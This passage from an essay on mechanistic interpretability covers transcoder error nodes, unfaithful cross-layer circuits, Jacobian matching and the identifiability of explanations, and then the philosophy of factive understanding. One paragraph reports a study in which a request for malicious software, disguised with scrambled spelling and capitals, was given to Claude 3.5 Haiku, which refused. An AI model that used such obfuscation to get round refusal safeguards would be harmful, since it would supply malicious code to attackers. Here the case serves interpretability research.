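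So the remainder isn't random noise that a reader could safely ignore. Being able to predict it is still a long way from understanding it, though, because the linear rule only yields another unlabelled vector. Engels and others suggest that some of the remainder consists of features the autoencoder hasn't learned, and some of "dense" structure, which is present on most inputs and which a method that favours sparsity tends to leave out. They fitted a curve to the unexplained share of variance in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B:

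$$0.186 + 2.708\,w^{-0.317}$$

where $w$ is the number of features. The curve gives about 0.31 for 16,000 features and 0.22 for a million, and it never falls below 0.186. That floor is an extrapolation for one method, and a different method might get under it. An autoencoder's error also concerns what is present at one place in the network, while a transcoder's concerns what an MLP computes, so the results may not carry over in detail.

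Removing the error nodes shows whether the network's behaviour depends on them. Marks and others, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the circuit, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Circuit tracing with transcoders has error nodes only for MLP outputs, which is mildly reassuring. But its full replacement model omits them at every layer at once, and this model changes the top token on half of the test prompts. Its attention patterns can also change, so the missing error terms may not directly cause all the damage.

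The buildup of errors is clearest in the image classifiers. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a 12-layer classifier (layers 0 to 11) and used them to replace more and more of its MLPs, working back from the last layer. On CIFAR-100 images, the transcoders explained about 91% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

| MLPs replaced | Correct on CIFAR-100 | Correct on ImageNet-100 |
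|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 80.42% |
| Layers 10–11 | 61.20% | 80.58% |
| Layers 7–11 | 62.08% | 80.44% |
| Layers 3–11 | 54.84% | 75.36% |
| All twelve | 51.12% | 68.90% |

Replacing the last five layers does not lower accuracy, but replacing all twelve lowers it by more than ten percentage points on either set. Errors in early layers have more layers in which to grow, although early layers may also be harder to replace. The loss also depends on the positions at which the MLPs are replaced. The classifier reads its answer from a single summary position, and when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs only there, in all twelve layers, accuracy stayed at 61.74% on CIFAR-100. The positions that represent image patches still ran on the original MLPs and sent correct information to the summary position.

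On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software, partly disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. The trace from these features back to the request stopped at the scrambled words, where almost all the nodes were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because the transcoder was trained on little text of this kind. It is still an awkward limitation, since people would particularly want to know what the model detected in a disguised request. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues likewise found that in many cases error nodes were too common for the important circuits to be traced.

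### When attention does the work

The graph for the scrambled request is at least visibly incomplete. When the important step happens in attention, a graph can have few error nodes and good scores and still leave that step unexplained. A path through the fixed attention patterns counts as fully explained in the replacement and completeness scores, even though nothing in the graph explains the patterns themselves.

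Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Earlier research on small transformers found that they do this with induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Here, such a head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it. The attribution graph has arrows from features for the word "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method might count as a step backwards here, since older methods could explain this.

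Everything in this graph could be true. The earlier "Sally" did lead to the later one. But suppose the passage had also mentioned an Uncle Tom and had ended with "Uncle". Someone who knew about the matching step would expect "Tom", while someone who had only the graph would have no basis for predicting the next word. Páez's test for understanding why requires being able to answer questions like this, so by that test the person with only the graph has learned a true cause of the output but still doesn't understand why the model produced it.

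The second example is a multiple-choice question that asks what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature active on the text following "(B)", along with a direct path from the letter itself and features that promote saying "B". The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year, which is the only part of the answer that requires knowledge of history.

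Searching further by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They conjecture that the features draw attention to the correct option, from which the model retrieves the letter. They also mention a rival account of the direct path, in which the network tags "B" and "1945" as belonging together and uses the tag to find the letter. They don't claim to have settled the matter. In many other cases, they report, their graphs were essentially useless because they left out attention.

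The obvious repair is to trace the attention scores as well. Each attention layer contains several heads, each with its own pattern. A head scores the match between a later position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ by

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} M x_j$$

up to scaling, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual-stream vectors after normalization and $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each vector is a sum of contributions from features and other sources. If $x_i = \sum_a u_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b v_b$, then

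$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b u_a^{\top} M v_b$$

so the score divides exactly into terms for pairs of contributions, one from each position. In the Aunt Sally passage, one would expect a large term for a feature meaning "this word is Aunt" at the end of the text, paired with one meaning "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally".

The number of feature pairs makes this difficult. With 235 active features at each position, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one head has about 55,000 pairs for a single pair of positions. Several heads may also contribute to the same effect, and then the terms for any one head can mislead. Finally, a score doesn't determine the attention weight by itself, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the competing positions.

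Kamath and colleagues took this approach when they added attention to the graphs, but it has not become standard. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in their 2026 library and list attention attribution as a next step, and Mao and colleagues and *DifFRACT* also hold it fixed. Even with this approach, the multiple-choice question would not be fully explained. The pairs might show that the "correct answer" features attract attention to 1945, but a researcher would still have to trace how those features became active there, back through the MLPs and their error nodes.

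## Can a replacement model give the right outputs by the wrong mechanism?

If a transcoder were trained so well that its error nodes disappeared, every graph would get perfect replacement and completeness scores. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even this transcoder might have learned a different function from the network's, one that matches it only on the training text. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network small enough that they could check a perfect transcoder against the network's true mechanism.

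### Two steps become one

The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which is 1 for true or −1 for false. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Lange and colleagues set the weights by hand. Four neurons in the first MLP check the two XORs:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

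One neuron in the second MLP combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

When $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$, the whole expression is true. Since $a-b-1$ is 1, $e$ is 1, and since $b-a-1$ is −3, $f$ is 0. Similarly, $g$ is 0 and $h$ is 1. The second MLP computes $1+1-1$, so $i$ is 1. If $c$ changes to 1, the second XOR becomes false. Then $e$ is still 1, but $g$ and $h$ are both 0, so $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$.

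Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced all of this output, so the transcoder had replaced a two-step computation with a one-step lookup table. Four of these features correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and they write the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel the intermediate values that don't apply.

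A simplified version shows how one step can be enough. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$ outputs 1 on the true input above and 0 on the other fifteen. Three similar units do the same for the other true inputs. The four outputs always sum to $i$, although none of the units uses $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

The two mechanisms give different answers if we change an intermediate value. If we set $e$ to 0 on the true input, the network's second MLP computes $0+1-1$, so the answer switches to false. The lookup doesn't depend on $e$ and still gives 1. Someone who had learned the mechanism from the transcoder would therefore be wrong about what the intermediate step does. Yet the transcoder matches the network on every input it could receive in normal use, and unlike in the $x^2$ example, no error term forces this agreement.

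Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly and recovered both steps. Their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, although they could also have read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which were still in the residual stream.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

The training loss penalizes each active feature according to the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. For vectors of equal length, this grows only with the square root of their number, so two vectors of length 1 give $\sqrt{2}$ and nine give 3. The tanh function then flattens the penalty further. If the activation and the constant $c$ are both 1, the penalty is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ for a feature that writes to one layer and $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$ for a feature that writes equally to two. The second decoder vector adds 0.13, while a separate feature in the later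 layer would add 0.76. So if a feature is already active in an early layer and can predict a later MLP's output, letting it write there adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature for the later step.

Lookup tables can need impractically many features. With $n$ XOR pairs instead of two, a network built in the same way needs $2n+1$ neurons, while the simplified lookup needs a unit for each of the $2^n$ true inputs, which is over a million when $n$ is 20. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible in richer settings. But the penalty applies only to features that are active on a given input, so inactive features don't add to it, however many there are. Shortcuts probably occur mainly where a few familiar cases, such as stock phrases and boilerplate, make up much of the training text.

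### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody has a complete account of a language model's mechanisms to compare a transcoder with, so the evidence from real models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also traced the top output on several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B. Nearly all the positive contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, whereas those in the per-layer graphs built up steadily with depth.

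These patterns fit the theory but don't establish it. Cross-layer features are meant to replace repeated amplification, so some shift towards early layers would happen even if the transcoder worked as intended.

A more specific case comes from the MIT License, a software licence that grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma-2-2B almost always completes the phrase with "sell". The per-layer graph contains two important groups of late features. One promotes forms of the word, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes present-tense verbs in general. Together they favour "sell", which suggests that the network applies general grammar and adds a correction for this particular text.

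The cross-layer graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mostly to early-layer features that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. It has no counterpart to the present-tense group. Someone reading this graph would conclude that the network had simply memorized the licence.

Lange and colleagues tested the present-tense features on new text. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 prompts containing lists of such verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the network's "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is reasonable evidence that the network has general machinery for verb forms, but weaker evidence that it relies on this machinery for the MIT License, because pushing it towards "selling" may work whether or not it normally chooses the verb form that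 way. Lange and colleagues concede that the cross-layer transcoder could be right here, and that the intermediate structure could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. The two accounts can't both be right about whether general grammar plays a part.

Ameisen and colleagues report a milder disagreement on the earlier capital-city analogy, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the cross-layer graph had shorter paths. Some of the difference looks harmless. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in layer 1. The shorter path also makes tracing more robust, since a single missing feature would break the longer one. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph doesn't show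 this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues say that if it occurs in the network, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the network.

Amplifying "Copenhagen" repeats a concept already there, while getting from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" produces a new one. Lange and colleagues suggest checking whether the later layers depend on what the earlier ones computed. If cutting the connection between the layers destroys the behaviour, the network was carrying out separate steps, and a graph that merges them is wrong.

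### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

Some readers of the study objected that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. They suggested testing the Boolean network on inputs other than 1 and −1, where the transcoder should fail. The simplified lookup does fail on some of these inputs. For example, if $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=1$, the network computes $e=2$ and so $i=1$, while the lookup gives 0.

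Lange replied that two mechanisms could give the same output for every input and still be different. For example, one program might multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. Both would always give the right answer, but a description of how the first works would be wrong for the second.

The objection is sound for someone who only wants to predict a network's answers, since either program would work. It is less convincing for someone who wants to understand why the network gave its answer. Some of the what-if questions in Páez's test are about the steps inside the network, and the two programs lead to different answers to those questions even though their outputs always agree.

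### Memorizing what the network did not memorize

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can get the mechanism wrong within a single layer. Per-layer transcoders are therefore not safe, even though their features can't skip layers as those in the Boolean example do. Olah thinks the error is limited, however, because the transcoder has to match the network's state after each layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

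Olah's one-layer network computes the absolute value of each number in its input. It needs two neurons for each number, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers almost exactly these neurons. But when copies of a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that is active on $p$ and outputs $p$. Nothing in the network corresponds to this feature. The sparsity penalty again favors it, because it lets the transcoder handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three.

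Suppose the extra feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and it adds this amount to each of the first three outputs. On $p$ it gives $(1,1,1)$, which is correct. If $x_1$ drops to 0.9, the network outputs $(0.9, 1, 1)$, but the feature gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. The transcoder therefore represents each of these outputs as depending on all three inputs.

The Jacobian of a layer is a table that records such dependencies. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes, so it plays the role that slope played in the $x^2$ example. For the first three numbers, the two Jacobians at $p$ are

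$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two tables, summed over all entries, to the training loss. In this example the sum is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a large network would be very expensive, but one can estimate the sum by comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small pushes in random directions:

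$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\|_2^2$$

Here $v$ is a random vector. In the toy model, this "Jacobian matching" removed the feature for $p$ but left some of the other features slightly inaccurate.

Olah has low confidence in the result and points out two difficulties. A transcoder could match the network's slopes artificially by using barely active features with large weights, which would change its slopes a lot but its outputs very little. A perfect match might also be undesirable. If the network spreads a concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian will include traces of those things, and a transcoder that matched it exactly would have to reproduce them.

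### How close transcoders come in practice

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures how well Jacobians match in real language models, using the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians. The score is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The two Jacobians at $p$ above would score 0.58. A per-layer transcoder for one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B scored only about 0.3, and the other layers gave similar results.

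Almost all of that agreement came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, which read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron of the MLP. On their own, these features matched the MLP's Jacobian about as well as the whole transcoder did. The remaining features scored about 0.05. Transcoders are meant to improve on single neurons, and this result casts some doubt on whether they do.

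The low scores don't show that the remaining features are fictions. Some of the mismatch may be the clutter that Olah would leave out, and Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes. The features also seem useful in one of their examples. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, while the transcoder has features specifically for "red" that each combine two to four neurons. But they are unsure how far the network itself represents such concepts.

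They also looked briefly at two open cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't reflect the network's computation. But the finding is ambiguous, because a feature that correctly described several layers working together might also resemble no single neuron.

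Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared a transcoder with known units in a language model. They trained a small network on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, which made most of the neurons they tested easy to interpret. They then trained a transcoder on one of these MLPs, with the same number of features and the same sparsity, so it could in principle have copied the MLP exactly. Its normalized error was only 0.01, far below the errors of the cross-layer transcoders described earlier. Yet when they matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. Rarely active neurons contribute little to the error, so they may account for much of the gap. Even so, a 1% error in very favourable conditions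 didn't mean that the transcoder had found the network's own parts.

### Training for the right mechanism

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each decoder vector separately, so that a feature that writes to nine layers incurs about the same penalty as nine features. They also suggest letting a feature write only to, say, the next five layers, which would rule out the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training. They had tested neither idea. A researcher who had tried separate penalties while training transcoders for Qwen 3 told them that the change made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

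Shabalin and Piotrowski started training with each feature reading in the direction of a neuron instead of a random direction. Training reached the same loss faster, and afterwards 92% of the features still read in roughly the direction of some neuron, compared with 11% under the usual method. But in one of their training set-ups, many features barely moved from where they started. The resemblance to neurons may therefore come more from the starting directions than from anything learned about the MLP during training.

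In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the network's own weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the originals, instead of training a substitute for the MLPs. They use training to search for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces and removing any combination of the others leaves the output intact. An adversarial procedure searches for the removals that would do the most damage. The lookup account of the Boolean network would fail this test, because the second MLP's neuron is unnecessary on that account, but removing it destroys the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method avoids the problem of a substitute that computes differently from the network, but it is not yet known whether it works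 on larger models.

### How many explanations fit?

All these remedies assume there is one right mechanism to find. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data could in principle determine the values of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability likewise single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. A network could do this in various ways, such as checking for "a or b, but not both", or for "a without b, or b without a".

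The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could be carrying them out. They found 159, including some for each algorithm, and all of them scored perfectly on a test that uses interventions. Most of these explanations contradict one another.

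The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

Different mechanisms can match a network's outputs, even layer by layer. These are toy networks, and their circuits only had to match the final answer, whereas a transcoder in circuit tracing is trained to match the output of every MLP. But the Boolean transcoder met this stricter requirement too, and its mechanism was still wrong.

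Choosing the simplest candidate doesn't ensure that its mechanism is right. Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't use sparsity to narrow the candidates to one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. In the Boolean network, the preference for sparsity helped select the wrong mechanism.

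They leave open whether it matters if more than one explanation fits a network. If an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network, several could serve equally well. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities. For someone who thinks understanding requires truth, whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on why they do.

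*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same evidence. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to tell the candidate explanations apart. The suggested remedy is to restrict what counts as an acceptable explanation. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the output. The remedy in this case is to test the network in more detail, usually with more targeted interventions.

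A factivist should treat the two cases differently. If Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" both through "Texas" and by a direct shortcut, either of which would be enough alone, an account of just one route is true but incomplete. The Boolean network has only one route to its answer, and the lookup account misdescribes it, so someone who accepts that account believes something false about the step she wanted to understand.

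## How could a false model give genuine understanding?

Non-factivists may well agree that the lookup account gives no understanding of the Boolean network's second step, but they reject the general rule that a false account can't give understanding.

### Elgin's argument from science

Elgin summarises the best-known argument for non-factivism in a short piece on her book *True Enough* (2017). In steps, it runs:

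1. Science gives people genuine understanding of the world.
2. Models that misrepresent the world are a central part of this understanding, and more than aids to reaching it.
3. Scientists know that these models are false, and they expect to replace them with better models, not with the plain truth.
4. So genuine understanding doesn't require its central commitments to be true.

Few people would deny the first premise. The third rules out the reply that scientists will understand things properly once they have removed the falsehoods. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin supports this premise with an example from Paul Teller. The speed of sound in air depends on temperature, pressure and the mix of gases, which all vary slightly from place to place in any real sample, so no single exact speed is true of the whole sample. Anyone who states one treats the air as more uniform than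 it is.

Most of the dispute is over the second premise, since factivists can reply that a model's false parts only help people reach the true ones. If the premise is right, the argument also counts against quasi-factivists like Kvanvig, who allow only peripheral falsehoods.

### The ideal gas

The standard example is the ideal gas law,

$$pV = nRT$$

where $p$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. Physicists derive it from a model in which a gas consists of particles that take up no space and exert no forces on one another.

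Suppose one such particle, of mass $m$, bounces back and forth at speed $v$ between two opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length $L$. It hits a given wall once every $2L/v$ seconds and delivers a momentum of $2mv$ each time, so its average force on the wall is $mv^2/L$. Dividing by the wall's area, $L^2$, gives a pressure of $mv^2/V$. For $N$ particles with various speeds towards that wall, the total is

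$$p = \frac{N m\, \overline{v^2}}{V}$$

where the bar marks an average. The temperature fixes this average, so halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure. The derivation also makes it clear why: in half the space, the particles hit each patch of wall twice as often.

Real molecules take up space and attract one another, so the model is false of every gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for both:

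$$\left(p + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here $a$ reflects the attraction between molecules and $b$ the space they occupy. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C, the two equations give these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar |

At 25 litres the ideal gas law is off by less than half a percent, but at half a litre its answer is about 25% too high. Elgin would call the ideal gas model "true enough" for most purposes at 25 litres, meaning that its departure from the truth is small enough to neglect.

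The pressure is nearly right, however, while the description of the molecules is not. Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* therefore distinguishes an idealization, a false assumption such as "the particles exert no forces", from an idealized representation, such as the gas law that the assumption makes possible. The law should be approximately true of the gases it explains, but the assumption need not be.

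### How a falsehood can help

Elgin calls a falsehood "felicitous" if its inaccuracy helps people see something about the target that would otherwise be hard to see. She explains this through exemplification, the way a sample draws attention to some of its own features. A paint card, for example, exemplifies a colour. The card is also rectangular and made of paper, but customers don't attribute those features to the paint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elgin adds that a card for jonquil yellow may differ slightly from the actual shade and still show a customer what that shade is like.

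A model likewise exemplifies a feature that it shares with its target. The ideal gas exemplifies the way pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another. Elgin describes the use of such a model in three stages, taken from the philosopher R.I.G. Hughes. First, the model stands for something, say the air in a balloon. The user then reasons within the model and finds that halving the volume doubles the pressure. Finally, the user applies the result to the balloon, treating the air as an ideal gas with complications that don't matter here.

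The last stage can go wrong because the user has to know which features of a model to carry over to the target. For example, diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a long, thin ellipse, although the real orbit is almost circular. The diagrams exemplify only the property of being an ellipse, so a reader who takes their proportions literally will be badly misled.

Elgin also argues that a more accurate model can give less understanding, because too much detail hides patterns. Physicists can describe a gas as accurately as they like with the virial equation,

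$$\frac{pV}{nRT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \cdots$$

in which the later terms bring in ever more detail about the forces between molecules. They still use the ideal gas law, which keeps only the 1. Elgin thinks they are right to, since listing the other terms wrongly suggests that they matter. She doesn't put this down to the limits of the human mind. In an abstract for a 2018 conference, *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin suggests that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand patterns in fluids or populations.

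The virial example shows the value of omission better than the value of falsehood. A strict factivist can accept omissions, and could say that $pV$ is roughly $nRT$ at low pressure, which is both simple and true. Other examples are harder to treat as omissions. To study natural selection without the effects of chance, biologists often represent a population as infinite, which misstates its size. Potochnik makes the same point about game-theoretic explanations of cooperation, which have to assume something about how organisms pass on their strategies. They assume, falsely, that each strategy spreads in proportion to its success.

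### Theories that people can use

Henk de Regt (2015) identifies understanding with a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. *From Explanation to Understanding* (de Regt, 2019) sets out a fuller criterion, under which scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent.

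A theory is intelligible to scientists if it has qualities they value for making it easier to use, such as being easy to visualise. Intelligibility therefore depends on the users' skills and background knowledge as well as on the theory. De Regt's proposed test is whether scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Someone who pictures a gas as a swarm of particles passes if she can tell that heating a sealed container makes the particles move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often and the pressure rises.

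Scientists need this skill because theories don't supply ready-made models. The ideal gas model doesn't follow from the general theory that gases consist of moving particles. Maxwell and Boltzmann had to judge which simplifications would let them apply Newton's laws, and de Regt argues that they could do so only because the theory was intelligible to them.

In *How false theories can yield genuine understanding* (2017), de Regt and Gijsbers go further and propose that a theory need only be effective, not true, to give understanding. According to Gurova's *The Uses of Truth* (2021), they call a theory effective if it tends to produce correct predictions, successful practical applications and fruitful ideas for further research. Newton's theory of gravitation is effective in this sense, although Einstein's theory has shown it to be false, while astrology and the theory that angels push the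 planets are not. Gurova adds that de Regt and Gijsbers also reject looser substitutes for truth, such as accurate representation, because they think some theories give understanding without meeting even these.

### Causal patterns

Potochnik ties understanding more closely to the facts. According to Potochnik's *Idealization and Many Aims*, to understand a phenomenon a person must grasp a causal pattern that the phenomenon really embodies and that bears on what the person wants to know. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing would change another. It can have exceptions and a limited range, as the ideal gas law does.

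One event can embody many such patterns. If a can of hairspray heats up in a parked car, the rising pressure in the can fits the ideal gas law, while the heat in the car comes from the greenhouse effect. Idealizations let a researcher concentrate on one pattern by treating the other influences as simpler than they are. Which idealizations are acceptable depends on her purpose. A biologist studying how natural selection spread a trait can assume an infinite population if chance didn't overwhelm selection, but she can't do so if she wants to know what chance contributed, because the assumption removes the effects of chance.

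Potochnik and Elgin agree on much, but Potochnik has two objections. First, Elgin allows a model to distort only factors that make no difference to the outcome, whereas a biologist may assume away chance even when it had some effect. Second, Elgin holds that commitments are acceptable when they fit together in a well-supported whole, but Potochnik doubts that science has such a whole, since different models of the same thing often contradict one another. The second objection may exaggerate the disagreement, because Elgin accepts that physicists can model an atomic nucleus as a liquid drop for one problem and as a rigid shell for another.

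The more important difference is over what must be right about a false model. Elgin requires the target to share the feature that the model exemplifies, and Potochnik requires the causal pattern to be present in the target. De Regt and Gijsbers require only that the model work well in use. Potochnik's view is the closest to factivism, and it even allows for knowledge, which is factive. A person can know that the air in a balloon embodies the pattern that $pV = nRT$ describes, even though nobody can know that the law holds exactly for that air.

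### Phlogiston and other useful errors

The main objection to non-factivism is that it would count too many false theories as explanations. Páez notes that critics will say that if explanations needn't be true, we have to accept as genuine explanations both Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and the phlogiston theory of burning.

De Regt discusses at length the phlogiston theory, which Georg Stahl proposed in 1703. According to the theory, inflammable materials contain a substance, phlogiston, which escapes into the air when they burn. Metals also lose phlogiston when strong heating turns them into a powder called calx. A candle in a closed vessel goes out, on this theory, because the air can absorb no more phlogiston. The theory guided good experiments. Henry Cavendish isolated hydrogen in 1766 and Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, and both described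 their discoveries in terms of phlogiston. But calx weighs more than the metal it came from, which is odd if the metal has lost something. Antoine Lavoisier explained the extra weight by proposing that burning takes in oxygen from the air.

A chemist who believed in phlogiston seems much like a man who blames an arsonist for an electrical fire. The chemist had a coherent theory and could use it to answer many questions, but phlogiston doesn't exist.

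De Regt accepts that phlogiston theory gave some understanding. Chemists of the time cared more about the qualities of substances than about their weights, and for them the theory was intelligible and fitted the observations well enough. It even explained why metals are alike in being shiny and malleable, which Lavoisier's theory couldn't do. De Regt concludes that both Priestley and Lavoisier understood combustion to some extent, and that it is hard to say who understood it better. Modern chemistry is better than either theory at prediction and explanation. De Regt's position is consistent, but it means accepting that two people can both understand why wood burns when one thinks the wood gives off a special substance and the other denies that the substance exists.

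A more modest reply is that phlogiston theory was partly true. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that it described the causal structure of the world partly correctly. For example, the theory treated burning, breathing and the formation of calx as the same kind of process, and all three do involve oxygen. So Stahl's followers plausibly understood something. But a factivist can agree, and attribute that understanding to the part of the theory that was true.

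Ptolemy's astronomy is harder for de Regt and Gijsbers, because astronomers used it for centuries to predict accurately where the planets would appear. If good predictions and practical uses are enough, the theory seems to have given understanding of why the planets move as they do. Potochnik can reject this conclusion because, although the planets' apparent paths form a real pattern, Ptolemy's Earth-centred circles do not produce it.

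Elgin and Potochnik can also distinguish between using a falsehood knowingly and claiming that it is true. Physicists who treat molecules as points know that they aren't points, while Stahl claimed that phlogiston existed. Potochnik holds that the assumption that gas molecules are points would be unacceptable as a central claim of a theory. But acknowledging a falsehood isn't enough to make it helpful, since a person could consult a horoscope while knowing that astrology is false.

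Carter and Gordon base the objection on ordinary disputes about who understands what. Suppose someone learned quantum mechanics from sham books. If people found out, they would take it as a reason to deny that he understands the subject, and an entirely non-factive view has trouble explaining why the facts should matter. Elgin agrees that they matter. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), she asks for a "sufficient but not slavish sensitivity to the facts", and in her 2004 article, also called *True Enough*, she points out that theories containing felicitous falsehoods still have testable consequences, so evidence can overturn them. She would reject even a perfectly coherent conspiracy theory because it has no such grounding.

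The objection is therefore a bigger problem for effectiveness than for Elgin's or Potochnik's view. Effectiveness also needs explaining. Gurova argues that predictions, applications and new research all depend on drawing inferences, and that people could hardly keep reaching correct conclusions from premises that weren't at least partly true. A non-factivist might answer that a model is a rule for getting from one truth to another, and that rules are neither true nor false. Even then, as Gurova notes, the user needs some true premises.

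### Páez on machine learning

Páez applies the non-factive view to AI. An explanation in the traditional sense has to be true, so it requires access to the inner workings of the thing explained, and Páez thinks people can't get this access to deep neural networks. Páez therefore recommends approximate models, which can indirectly reveal facts about the system that people couldn't otherwise discover, even where the models are unfaithful to it.

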